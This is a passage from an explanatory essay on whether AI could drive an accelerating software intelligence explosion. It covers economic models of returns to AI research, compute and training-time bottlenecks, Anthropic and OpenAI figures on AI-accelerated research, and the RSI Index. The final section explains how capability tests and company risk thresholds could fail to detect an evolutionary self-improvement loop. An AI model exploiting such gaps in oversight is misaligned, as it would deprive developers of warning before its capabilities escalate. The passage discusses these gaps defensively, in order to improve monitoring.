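Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges also include values below 1. The data don't yet show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

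The researchers behind some of these numbers largely agree. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough. They think targeted experiments would settle more than further estimates from weak historical data.

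### Why cheaper AI labor is not enough

The simple case assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli drops that assumption and separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. In the model, growth accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. Even with unlimited free AI labor, total research can't exceed

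L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human research, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If σ is 0, every task is essential in a fixed proportion, and automating 90% of tasks raises research at most tenfold. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold. Nobody has measured σ well for AI research, so the limit could be anywhere between these figures or higher.

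If capability alone improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the chips can't run any more AI researchers, so the same number have to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the returns separately for efficiency and capability. Efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The estimate for capability is 3.45. It is based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

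Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. This result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs so, as Tadepalli points out, it does not mean there is a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the more likely bottleneck.

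That gives evolved kernels a more direct role than the four-day figure suggests. In Tadepalli's model, the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running models, not training them. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made training cheaper, so it adds no AI researchers directly. AlphaEvolve's faster attention kernel is closer to what the model measures because it cut the cost of running a model. But attention is only part of that cost, and Google reported the speedup for one configuration of one model.

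### Scarce compute and slow experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments, running AI researchers and training new models as separate uses of compute, and a shortage of compute for any of them could hold back the others.

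How serious this is depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main analysis, labor and compute were strong substitutes, which would let a large AI workforce make progress without many more chips. They caution that the result could reverse if progress depends on experiments with models as large as the best current ones, because more thinking can't replace those experiments.

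In the search that found the optimizer Lion, many candidates kept improving on small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. A loop that can run only small experiments may therefore compound its gains only on small tasks.

Demand for research compute is high at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A laboratory would evidently find a use for compute saved by an evolved kernel. But OpenAI also says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

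Training and testing time is a separate limit. Suppose a new generation of a model takes two months of research and four months of training and testing. If AI did all the research instantly, each generation would still take four months, so progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. Choosing experiments well, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, saves compute before the final training run but doesn't shorten the run itself.

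### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the main figures come with substantial caveats:

| Measure | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Doesn't measure how much the code matters |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
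| Research staff's estimate of their output with Claude | 4 times as much (median of 130 people) | Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower |
| Speedup of a small training program | 52 times, up from about 3 times a year earlier | Depends on how inefficient the starting program was |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that training program four times as fast, so Claude is now far better than people at this task. This doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

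Anthropic also describes a complete research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method. The solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

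People still have an advantage in deciding what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that Claude may be useful for catching mistakes but not yet ready to decide what to work on.

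By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures running time, not results, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Part of the increase also came from giving agents more chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. A company can keep doing this only until it runs out of chips. For the gains to compound, it has to get more research from each chip.

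The same announcement introduces the RSI Index, which combines OpenAI's internal tests of skills needed for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI lists these scores for its three GPT-5.6 models and their predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) | GPT-5.6 Terra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| KernelGen 1P (writing kernels) | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
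| NanoGPT (training a small language model) | 2.65 | 1.66 | 14.5 | 9.69 |
| PostTrainBench Lite (improving another model) | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

A plain average of the four tests would give Sol 47.3%, but the index is calculated differently. Sol scores about twice as high as GPT-5.5 on writing kernels, but no model reaches 15% on NanoGPT, the test closest to the work that evolved Lion.

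Sol is a better improver than GPT-5.5 on these tasks. The index doesn't show how much of that advance came from GPT-5.5, since OpenAI's researchers and a growing supply of chips also contributed. For the gains to compound, each model would have to contribute enough to make its successor a better improver.

### Evolutionary search or directed research?

The two companies mostly describe directed research, in which a person sets a goal and an agent carries out the work. Neither gives a figure for how much of its research uses evolutionary search.

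Anthropic's speed test is close to an evolutionary loop. Claude repeatedly rewrites the training program, runs it and times it, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. The supervision project is harder to classify. Its agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, which is directed research, but they also worked in parallel, saw their scores and shared their findings, so good ideas could spread among them much as they do through an archive.

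OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026, and by August the agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a very small part of their output. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a case in which the AI had more freedom. Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from fairly loose instructions, but people had decided that Luna should exist and what it was for.

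So research can speed up a great deal while AI does little of the high-level planning. People do that planning at both companies, so the speedup doesn't show that research can do without it.

### Is progress already accelerating?

In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. But they find that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". They think the main obstacles are the quality of feedback, interference between successive changes, and a lack of independent testing.

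Anthropic makes the strongest case that the gains do build on one another. It argues that even a conservative reading of its evidence "implies compounding acceleration". In its view, most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, each person can steer far more work than before. It also points to the length of tasks models can complete, which now doubles about every four months instead of every seven.

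The argument establishes that AI can make a laboratory much faster, but not that the laboratory would keep accelerating. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work and the rest no longer takes any human time, each person could get up to 20 times as much done. After that, the pace would level off unless the 5% kept shrinking, which is the capability condition in Tadepalli's model. Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, as human review has become a bottleneck since Claude began writing most of the code.

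The trend in task lengths is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46% of the growth and more compute for the rest. The number of researchers has also been growing quickly. A clear test would check whether progress speeds up when compute and human labor are held constant, and no company has run one.

Wu and colleagues are therefore more convincing about what the evidence establishes. Anthropic may still be right about the future, because the published studies cover small systems, while the company can observe changes across a whole laboratory. Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, and that efficiency gains will most likely keep compounding while people still set the direction.

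### Would risk thresholds detect such a loop?

Leading AI companies set risk thresholds in advance and commit to stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI has thresholds for AI self-improvement, among other risks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that none of the three models it covers reaches the High level for self-improvement, although OpenAI treats all three as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks.

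The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had in spring 2025 set thresholds both for what an agent can do and for how much faster research gets. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by letting the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

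None of these definitions requires a system to plan, so an evolutionary loop could in principle meet them. But a test of an agent's abilities could easily miss such a loop, because these tests usually give a single agent a task and a time limit, while the loop gets its results from thousands of proposals, an archive and an evaluator. AIDE² showed that the scaffold can matter as much as the model, so a rating based on the original scaffold could be out of date after a week of automated search.

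A measure of research speed would include whatever the loop contributed, with or without planning. But it would detect a change only after it had happened, and the company would have to separate the loop's effect from that of new staff and chips. It would also miss small gains. It would take about 160 successive savings of 1% to cut training time to a fifth. To get an earlier warning, a company could run its ability tests on the model inside its best evolutionary loop, with as many trials as the loop would get in real use.
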